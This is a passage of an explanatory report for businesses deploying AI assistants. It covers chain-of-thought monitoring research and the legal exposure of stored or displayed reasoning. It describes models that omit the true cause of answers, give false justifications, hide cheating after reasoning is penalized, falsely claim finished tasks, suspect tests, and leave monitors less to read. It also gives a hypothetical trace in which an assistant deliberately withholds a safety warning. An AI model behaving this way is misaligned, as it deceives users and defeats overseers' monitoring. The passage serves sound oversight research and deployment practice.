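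In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 test environments. In each one, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The researchers need to know the right answer to that question, and *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes three ways to make sure they do.

| Method | Example | What the monitor has to detect |
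|---|---|---|
| Change one thing in the prompt | Add a patient's own guess at the diagnosis | Whether the guess influenced the model |
| Use problems with few known solutions | A physics problem with three known solution paths | Whether the model followed one of them |
| Use tasks whose outcome reveals the conduct | A coding task that nobody can complete honestly | Whether the model cheated to pass the tests |

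The monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 99% scores 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. Random guessing scores 0.25.

A model given a changed prompt might have given the same answer without the change. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers. Guan and colleagues give any monitor that flags at least that share a full score for catching real cases. In their example, the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a full score. Scores from this method may therefore be somewhat too high.

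Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only actions and answers, and monitors that read everything did best. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But the monitors often failed to detect when a model had sided with a user in a moral dispute to please that user. They also missed cases in which a model's tools had failed and the model claimed to have finished the job, a lie that probably takes no reasoning to produce. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have helped them interpret other OpenAI models.

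*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) measured the difference in a setting closer to a deployer's. The researchers added a misleading sentence to medical questions, then asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. The table shows how many of the misled answers GPT-4.1 mini caught when set to flag 5% of the clean answers.

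| Model being monitored | Monitor read the reasoning | Monitor read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% | 23% |
| A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% |

The monitor had guidance on what corrupted reasoning looks like. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote that guidance after studying the same data, so it would probably help less on new cases. Without this guidance, the monitor caught 46% from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and the smaller model's reasoning was no more useful to the monitor than its answers. A deployer therefore can't assume that a monitor will do well just because it can read the reasoning.

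The study also shows why a clean-looking answer provides little reassurance. When the misleading sentence simply asserted that a wrong option was correct, many answers never mentioned the assertion. Depending on the model, between 61% and 88% of those answers still gave that option.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) compared reasoning with answers across 12 open-weight models. He put 498 multiple-choice questions to each model, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer, making 41,832 runs in all. The hints included a professor's opinion and a supposedly stolen answer key. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of answers, so they appeared less than a third as often in the answers.

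For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss what influenced it. Under either explanation, a deployer whose monitor reads only short answers has very little evidence of what influenced them.

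### When the reasoning leaves out the real reason

A monitor can use only what the model writes down. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 hints like Young's to test how much their written reasoning leaves out. When a hint had helped produce the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

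Anthropic then trained models to exploit hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Often it contained a false justification for the wrong answer instead. The equivalent at the furniture chain would be a careful justification for a refund that the model had chosen for other reasons.

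These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as his main judge, Young found that R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where it influenced the answer, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment. His two judging methods also produced different rates for the same Qwen3.5-27B traces, 68.3% and 98.9%.

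Models also acknowledge some kinds of influence more often than others. By the main judge's count, they acknowledged the supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of influenced cases, but a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%. A customer who writes "you already promised me 25%" applies pressure similar to that claim. If these results carry over to refunds, the chain's monitor would be more likely to miss that pressure than open rule-breaking.

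METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that reasoning can be good evidence even when it isn't a faithful account. Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing out any reasoning. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that the models couldn't otherwise solve, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue.

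In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out.

METR also asked o3 to judge whether a model had solved the problem honestly, showing it the model's reasoning and answer but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, which models often failed to mention. One likely reason is that a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if none of the working leads to it.

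METR had to use unnatural prompts to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made the models mention the clues more often. Hard math problems also give a monitor much more written reasoning to check than a refund decision does. A model could make a customer a lower offer because of their surname without mentioning it. Monitoring works better on an agent that has to plan several steps to cover up a failed task, because the agent would probably need to write the plan down.

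The monitor also has to be competent in the subject. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three OpenAI models as a jury to grade another model's analysis of security flaws in computer code. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. The jury still matched the human grades in only 42% of 59 cases, whereas marking every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across the three models it judged, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Before relying on a monitor, the chain should test it on refund cases that its staff have already judged.

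### Does showing the reasoning spoil the evidence?

Providers' most serious argument for hiding reasoning is that showing it to users would eventually make it useless for monitoring. Users would see embarrassing text, and the provider would train the model to write something more presentable. The model might then learn to leave out signs of misconduct while continuing to misbehave.

There is good evidence that this kind of training can do harm. OpenAI found in 2025 that when a model was penalized for "bad thoughts", it stopped mentioning cheating in its reasoning but still cheated some of the time. This makes monitoring less effective than if the thoughts had not been penalized, because the remaining cheating is harder to detect.

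The harm seems to depend on how much pressure the training puts on the reasoning. Guan and colleagues tested two kinds of training on models the size of o4-mini. When they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict, monitorability fell sharply, mainly because the reasoning became much shorter. When they penalized any mention of three topics, including cheating, monitorability dropped in only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect that the topics rarely came up in training.

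OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning during some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, largely accepts this. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence had removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

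Showing a trace to a customer doesn't change the model, so the argument for hiding traces is weak where it assumes that display leads to training. If the furniture chain rents a closed model or runs an unmodified open-weight one, its customers' reactions can't alter how the model reasons. The chain may have other reasons to hide the traces, but it doesn't need to worry that showing them will make them less reliable for monitoring.

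A deployer that tunes its own model does need to worry, because customers' reactions can enter its training data in ways nobody intended:

- **Ratings:** A customer who can see the reasoning may give a thumbs-down because of an ugly thought, even if the answer was good. Training on that rating puts pressure on the reasoning.
- **Examples:** Staff who pick out good conversations for training may prefer the ones with tidy reasoning, and the model will learn to write tidily.
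- **Spillover:** Guan and colleagues note that rewarding only the answer can sometimes change the reasoning as well.

Such a deployer should keep stored reasoning out of training and collect its ratings from people who saw only the answer. It could then show users the reasoning without training on their reactions to it. Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't protect it from the company's own training process. OpenAI gave users of its hosted models only summaries, but its training process still graded some of the raw reasoning.

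### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model without that control would find it hard to disguise misconduct. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, has much more control. When OpenAI gave models rules for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra followed them in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

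Astra's reasoning is also less informative when nobody asks the model to change it. OpenAI compared the two models using the December 2025 evaluations, with some additions.

| What the monitor read | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

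Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests. It didn't in two others, because Astra argued for its answer as if it had reached it independently, when something in the prompt had influenced it.

The improvement in the middle row is only partly good news. Astra's answers did mention such influences more often in two tests, but OpenAI attributed some of the other gains to flaws in the tests.

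The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra also depends less on written reasoning. It estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

OpenAI has not established why Astra gained more control over its reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. The control grew during reinforcement learning and is correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. This might be because a model that depends less on its written reasoning has more freedom in what it writes there, but OpenAI has not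 shown this.

The release set off a dispute about whether OpenAI should accept such a decline. Forkast reported that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams had publicly expressed deep concern. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that monitorability could be destroyed by scaling up "opaque recurrence", in which a model carries its thinking forward as internal numbers instead of words. OpenAI's statement about architecture deals with Astra's control over its reasoning, so it doesn't address his warning about future designs.

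The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had warned of "unchecked alien intelligence". OpenAI promised extra monitoring to detect and contain misaligned actions, but Gizmodo found the system card "not reassuring" on that point.

OpenAI defends itself in its *Safety overview* (2026) by arguing that Astra behaves better than its predecessor and so gives monitors less to find. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the company's monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

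This evidence is limited because OpenAI's production monitor reads the reasoning along with the actions, so a model could get fewer flags just by writing less that incriminates it. The action-only results suggest this doesn't explain the whole difference, since Astra's actions were easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

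Astra is probably better behaved in ordinary coding work, but OpenAI is less able to check whether it is. The company acknowledges that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misconduct.

A deployer should retest its monitor whenever it changes models. If alarms fall after an upgrade, the new model may be behaving better, or it may be writing less reasoning. The deployer can check whether it is writing less by counting empty traces and comparing the length of the reasoning before and after the upgrade.

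A deployer that runs its own model can also try to make it easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model at higher reasoning effort could often match a larger one at lower effort, and that its reasoning was easier to monitor. The extra reasoning takes more computing and the model may be slightly less capable, a trade-off they call the "monitorability tax". The chain could test whether gpt-oss-20b at high effort handles refunds as well as gpt-oss-120b at low effort.

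### What a deployer can monitor with only summaries

A monitor that relies on a provider's summaries may often have nothing to read. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattack tasks. A summary that mentions a problem is worth investigating, but a deployer can conclude very little from a clean or missing one.

The deployer can still see the model's actions and answers, apply its own rules and run tests. These measures cover much of the monitoring the furniture chain needs.

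| Problem | How to look for it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A refund above the ceiling | Compare each payment with the order | Very little, if the records are right |
| The assistant opens another customer's order | Compare each lookup with the account in use | Lookups outside the logged tools |
| A promise the shop doesn't make | Have a monitor compare the answer with the written policy | Vague or implied promises |
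| Lower offers for some surnames | Rerun cases with only the name changed | The reason for any single offer |
| Deliberately poor work | Compare results with those on similar tasks | Whether the failure was deliberate |

The first two checks don't need a language model. Ordinary software can compare a payment with a price and give the same result every time. The chain should use such checks wherever it can state the rule exactly, even if it has the raw reasoning.

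The deployer can also ask the model afterwards about what it did. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning that the question prompted. The model's reply to the user helped less, so a deployer that sees only the reply should expect a modest gain.

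Some providers also do their own monitoring. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and its monitor can read the raw reasoning. The monitor looks for misconduct that OpenAI has defined, such as getting around security controls. It isn't designed to check refunds against the furniture chain's damage policy, which entitles a customer to 10%, so the chain would still have to detect a wrong refund itself.

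If a deployer needs to know why a model made each decision, as a hospital might, these substitutes may not be enough. Working from answers, Linzmayer and Elhadad's monitor caught at most 32% of any model's misled decisions, including those of GPT-5.4, whose reasoning OpenAI hides. The hospital could use an open-weight model and read its reasoning, but that model might give worse answers. In the same study, GPT-5.4 adopted the misleading suggestions less often than either open-weight model, so the hospital would have to weigh fewer errors against a better chance of catching them.

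### Ten incidents among 50,000 conversations

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose the chain's assistant has 50,000 conversations a day and does something seriously wrong in 10 of them. The monitor catches 80% of real incidents and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other conversations.

- Real incidents caught: 10 × 80% = 8
- False alarms: 49,990 × 1% = about 500
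- Share of alarms that are real: 8 ÷ 508 = about 1.6%

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, checking all 508 takes about 42 hours of work every day. The reviewers would also see more than 60 false alarms for each real incident and might start dismissing alarms without reading them properly.

Flagged conversations therefore need a second review before a person sees them. Suppose a stronger model reads each one with its full record and passes on 90% of the real incidents and 5% of the false alarms.

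| Stage | Real incidents | Innocent conversations | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 49,990 | 4,167 hours |
| After the first monitor | 8 | 500 | 42 hours |
| After the second review | About 7 | 25 | Under 3 hours |

One person can now read everything that remains, but the two stages together catch 72% of incidents instead of 80%. The second review is likely to do worse than this if it uses the same model and text as the first, since it may repeat the same mistakes. Guan and colleagues suggest combining monitors that see different parts of the record. One monitor in the chain could read the reasoning while another checks only the actions and the answer.

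A monitor's published score doesn't predict this workload. On OpenAI's measure, the monitor that reads the chain of thought scores 0.79 whether there are 10 incidents a day or 1,000. With 1,000, it would raise 1,290 alarms, 62% of them real. OpenAI designed the measure to ignore how common misconduct is so that researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. A deployer choosing a monitor needs to know its false-alarm rate on the deployer's own ordinary traffic.

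That rate may be much higher than 1%. METR's detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions, which would mean about 1,900 false alarms a day for the chain. The 5% setting in Linzmayer and Elhadad's study would mean 2,500. Guan and colleagues think their monitors would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in their tests. The chain can learn its own rate only by running the monitor on its own conversations for a few weeks before acting on the alarms.

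The chain can plant invented incidents and count how many the monitor misses, as it does with leaks to test its filters. Some should have reasoning that never mentions the real cause, because a test made only of obvious confessions would make the monitor look better than it is.

The response to an alarm should depend on the potential harm. OpenAI's internal system pages its security team only for the highest-priority alarms and flags the others less urgently. The chain could hold an unusually large refund until the second review finishes, which might take a minute, and leave smaller ones for a daily check. It should never refuse a refund because of an alarm alone, since nothing went wrong in about 500 of the day's 508 flagged conversations.

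## Legal liability and demands to hand over reasoning

The traces and alerts that the furniture chain keeps for monitoring can become evidence in a dispute. A dispute can also arise if a customer reads something false or misleading in the reasoning. No court appears to have ruled yet on a company's liability for a model's reasoning, so a deployer has to rely on cases about chatbot answers and on general law.

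| Area of law | Raw reasoning shown | Summary shown | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false claim about a third person may count as published | The same, including errors the summarizer added | Usually unpublished, unless it leaks |
| Consumer protection | May mislead customers about a price, a policy or a decision | May mislead by omitting the real reason | May prove that an answer was misleading |
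| Product liability | Dangerous instructions may reach the user | The same, if the summary repeats them | May help to prove a defect |

### False statements about people

In the United States and many other countries, a defamation claim requires that the statement reach someone other than the person it describes. Dana Whitlock therefore usually couldn't sue over "Is she trying it on?" if only she had read it. She would have a better case if the trace had appeared on another customer's screen. The risk is greater for a general-purpose chatbot, which might display a trace that wrongly attributes a fraud conviction to a named builder.

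Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. It held Google directly responsible because an overview is Google's own content and not just a list of search results, as Moody reported in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). A court that took the same approach would probably treat a displayed reasoning trace as the deployer's own content, since a trace also contains new statements.

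In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia was more forgiving, ruling for OpenAI over a false ChatGPT statement that the radio host Mark Walters faced an embezzlement claim. ChatGPT had generated the statement for a journalist, who didn't believe it. The court did so partly because a reasonable reader would have known from ChatGPT's warnings and the circumstances not to take the text as fact.

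### Misleading customers

A business can't escape liability for a false promise by blaming its chatbot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are now charging businesses for policies that their chatbots invent.

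Displayed reasoning gives customers more text to rely on. If the furniture chain's assistant wrote "policy says full refund if the scratch is deeper than 2 mm" in a visible trace, then offered a 10% refund, a customer could reasonably ask for the rest. The chain would have to show that the rule didn't exist.

Summaries carry a different risk, because a summary that leaves out the deciding reason for an offer may be deceptive under US law. The law bans deceptive business practices, including omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important.

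Hidden reasoning does not by itself mislead anyone, but it can show that an answer was false. If the assistant tells Whitlock that "10% is the most we can offer", the trace would show that the assistant had the 25% figure when it answered.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. Each member state must pass a law to implement it. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

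A chain that rents its model can still be liable. Anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker by putting their name or trademark on it counts as the manufacturer, and this probably includes a chain whose assistant carries its brand. The model's provider may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either company.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as a refund that is $10 too small. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money, and cites JPMorgan, which leaves such losses with the client.

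Suppose a customer with a small child asks the assistant whether she has to fix her new bookcase to the wall. The assistant says she doesn't have to if the floor is level. Its hidden reasoning reads: "Safety sheet: can tip over unless fixed to wall. She rents and doesn't want holes. Say it's fine on a level floor." The bookcase later falls on the child.

The chain could argue that bad advice is not a defective product, since the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The family could reply that, unlike a newspaper, which only carries advice, the assistant is software that wrote unsafe advice even though it had the safety sheet. The trace would support that reply because it shows that the assistant had the warning and left it out. No court has yet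 decided the point under the new directive.

US courts are hearing similar arguments. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

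The directive's rules on evidence matter most for stored reasoning. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the chain to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the chain fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the chain proves otherwise. The court may also require the chain to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so raw logs may not be enough.

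If the chain deleted a trace on schedule, before it had any reason to expect a claim, the trace would probably not count as evidence at its disposal. The family must sue within three years of learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, and normally within 10 years of the product's release. If the chain keeps traces for only 30 days, it will therefore usually have deleted the trace by the time the family sues.

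Each country's own law still governs claims that depend on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was enough.

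### Does the label "thinking" help?

A label can change what a reasonable reader takes a text to mean, as the Walters case shows. The label "Unchecked working notes, may contain errors" should therefore help a deployer more than "thinking". Some readers will take "thinking" to mean the text is provisional, but others will take it as a candid account of how the model decided. The "thinking" panel in Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues' experiment raised trust in the chatbot.

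Even a good label gives a deployer only limited protection. The Product Liability Directive bans contract terms that exclude or limit a company's liability to an injured person. But it requires courts to consider a product's labelling and presentation when they decide whether the product was defective, so a clear warning may still help the deployer. The warning will help less if the deployer knows that people ignore it. No court appears to have considered a label on reasoning text.

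### When hidden reasoning shows a known danger

The bookcase trace may not legally prove that the chain knew about the danger and kept quiet, even though it looks like proof. A company's knowledge usually means what its employees knew, and no employee had read the trace. The Air Canada and Munich decisions made companies responsible for their software's statements to people, which is different from treating the software's text as the company's knowledge.

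In *Starbuck v. Google*, the closest case so far, the activist Robby Starbuck sued over false statements by Google's chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. He alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and that he learned this from the chatbot itself. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a way to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that a speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

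A Delaware judge allowed the case to go ahead on 24 July 2026. She called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling suggests that a court may let a claimant use a model's text to investigate what its maker knew, though the judge did not find that a chatbot can describe its own programming.

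A reasoning trace would be better evidence than Bard's later account of itself, because the model writes the trace while producing the answer. It is still uncertain evidence, since written reasoning often omits the real cause of the answer. But the family in the bookcase case wouldn't have to prove why the model gave the advice. The trace proves that the safety warning was available to the assistant, even if the rest of the trace is unfaithful.

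The chain's position gets worse as its staff learn more.

| What happened to the trace | What the family could argue | What the chain could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody read it | The chain should have tested its safety advice | No employee knew of the problem |
| The monitor flagged it, and nobody looked | The chain ignored a warning | Most alarms are false |
| An engineer read it and changed nothing | The chain knew | Very little |
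| An engineer read it and fixed the fault the next day | The chain should have warned earlier customers | It acted as soon as it knew |

It would be a mistake for the chain to avoid looking at the reasoning in the belief that this is safer. A negligence claim can succeed if the chain should have known of the danger, and a court may see a decision not to look as reckless. Under the EU directive, the family doesn't need to prove that the chain knew anything. Monitoring also gives the chain a chance to correct the advice before anyone is hurt. The chain should decide in advance who must act on a safety alert and how quickly, because an alert that nobody acts on may be worse for it in court than no alert.

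### A customer's right to a copy

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, including stored reasoning that concerns them, even if the company has never shown it to anyone. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

Two decisions of the Court of Justice help to show how much of Whitlock's trace is her personal data. In 2017, the court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data, because personal data includes opinions about a person as well as facts. By that reasoning, "Is she trying it on?" is Whitlock's personal data, even if it embarrasses the shop. But in 2014, the court held that the legal analysis in a residence permit file was not personal data, although the file contained personal data. The rule about offering 10% before 25% looks more like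 that analysis, because it applies to every customer.

Whitlock has a right to a copy of her data, but not necessarily to the whole document. The court ruled in 2023 that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction, which may mean providing extracts or entire documents if the data would make no sense alone. The shop could send Whitlock the sentences about her and leave out its bargaining rules. It also has to protect other people, so it should remove other customers' details.

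Encrypted reasoning blocks are harder to handle because the shop holds them but can't read them. A provider that processes data on the shop's behalf has to help the shop answer access requests, but it is unclear whether that help includes decrypting the reasoning. The shop should tell Whitlock that the blocks exist and ask the provider what it can supply. This difficulty is another reason to delete the blocks when the conversation closes.

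### A right to an explanation

People can't tell from a copy of their data why a company turned them down. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a woman was refused a phone contract because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, the explanation must be detailed enough for people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

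The ruling does not entitle people to raw reasoning. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

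This right covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Rejecting a job application could qualify, but offering a $24 refund almost certainly wouldn't.

A reasoning trace would also be a poor explanation because it may not be true. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) raises this objection. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' legal reasoning, raises it too, since a trace may cite a rule that had no effect on the outcome. If the chain sent an applicant such a trace as the reason for her rejection, the explanation might be false, and she might contest the wrong point.

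The chain can write a better explanation by rerunning the decision with one fact changed at a time. Suppose its hiring tool rejects an applicant for a warehouse job. If the tool accepts her when two years of warehouse experience are added to her application, and other changes make no difference, the chain can tell her that. It should also rerun the application with a different age and name, since an explanation about experience would mislead her if changing her age also got her accepted.

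Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 can apply even when a person took the final decision, so it can cover cases that the GDPR right misses. It doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right.

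The start date of Article 86 is unclear. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a later delay to Chapter III, which contains the high-risk rules, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the delayed rules include those that classify a hiring tool as high-risk, so Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. BEUC wants official guidelines that would require companies to explain such decisions without waiting for a request. The Austrian government commissioned Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which has a section on responding to requests.

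### Reasoning as evidence in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. These can include AI chat logs if the logs are relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case, according to Williams Mullen's *AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026). Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, gives a sample demand for "prompts, outputs, settings, and logs" from generative AI. The sample doesn't mention reasoning, but a stored reasoning trace is model output and part of a log, so deployers should assume that such a demand covers it.

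The duty to preserve evidence can begin long before anyone sues. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* says that a complaint, a subpoena or the company's own discovery of a possible claim can trigger the duty, and that no court has created a special standard for generative AI. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) notes that once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep anything potentially relevant, however its retention policy classifies it. A company therefore can't avoid the duty by leaving traces off its official list of records.

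The lawsuits against OpenAI by The New York Times, other news organizations and authors show how large a demand can become. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She refused OpenAI's request to reconsider, finding that the company had not shown a risk to users' privacy, given that removal and a protective order limiting use of the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

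OpenAI had proposed searching the sample and producing only the chats that involved the news organizations' work. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that plan, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

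Reports of the orders mention conversations and output logs but not reasoning, so it is unclear whether the material included any. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample of 20 million chats runs from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so most of the chats can't contain reasoning from such a model. Even after that, users saw summaries, so the stored conversations may not include the raw reasoning. The orders therefore don't establish whether hidden reasoning counts as output.

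The sample also left out business customers and companies that use OpenAI's API, so deployers' conversations with their own customers were not affected. A court could still order a deployer to produce those conversations in a case involving that deployer.

A deployer that holds only encrypted blocks can hand them over, but the other side can't read them and might then subpoena the provider. The deployer should warn the provider early, because the provider's copy may expire within 30 days.

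### Demands from regulators

On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

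Neither report mentions reasoning, but a demand for documents about incidents could easily cover it, since an agent's trace may be the best record of why the agent broke into a website. The FTC plans to send demands to more organizations, but so far it has focused on companies that build AI models. A furniture chain is more likely to hear from the FTC or a state attorney general about what its own assistant told customers. On the day the FTC sent its October demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users about ChatGPT's safety.

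The European Commission sent its first information requests under new AI Act powers to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2 September 2026). The power to demand documents, described on the Commission's *Article 91* page, applies to providers of general-purpose models, not to businesses that only use them. An ordinary deployer is more likely to deal with a data protection authority, which can demand access to any personal data it needs for an investigation, including personal data in stored reasoning.

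American state laws on reporting AI incidents also leave out ordinary deployers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most advanced models. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The furniture chain has no such duty, though a developer investigating an incident might ask it for traces.

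### Answering a request

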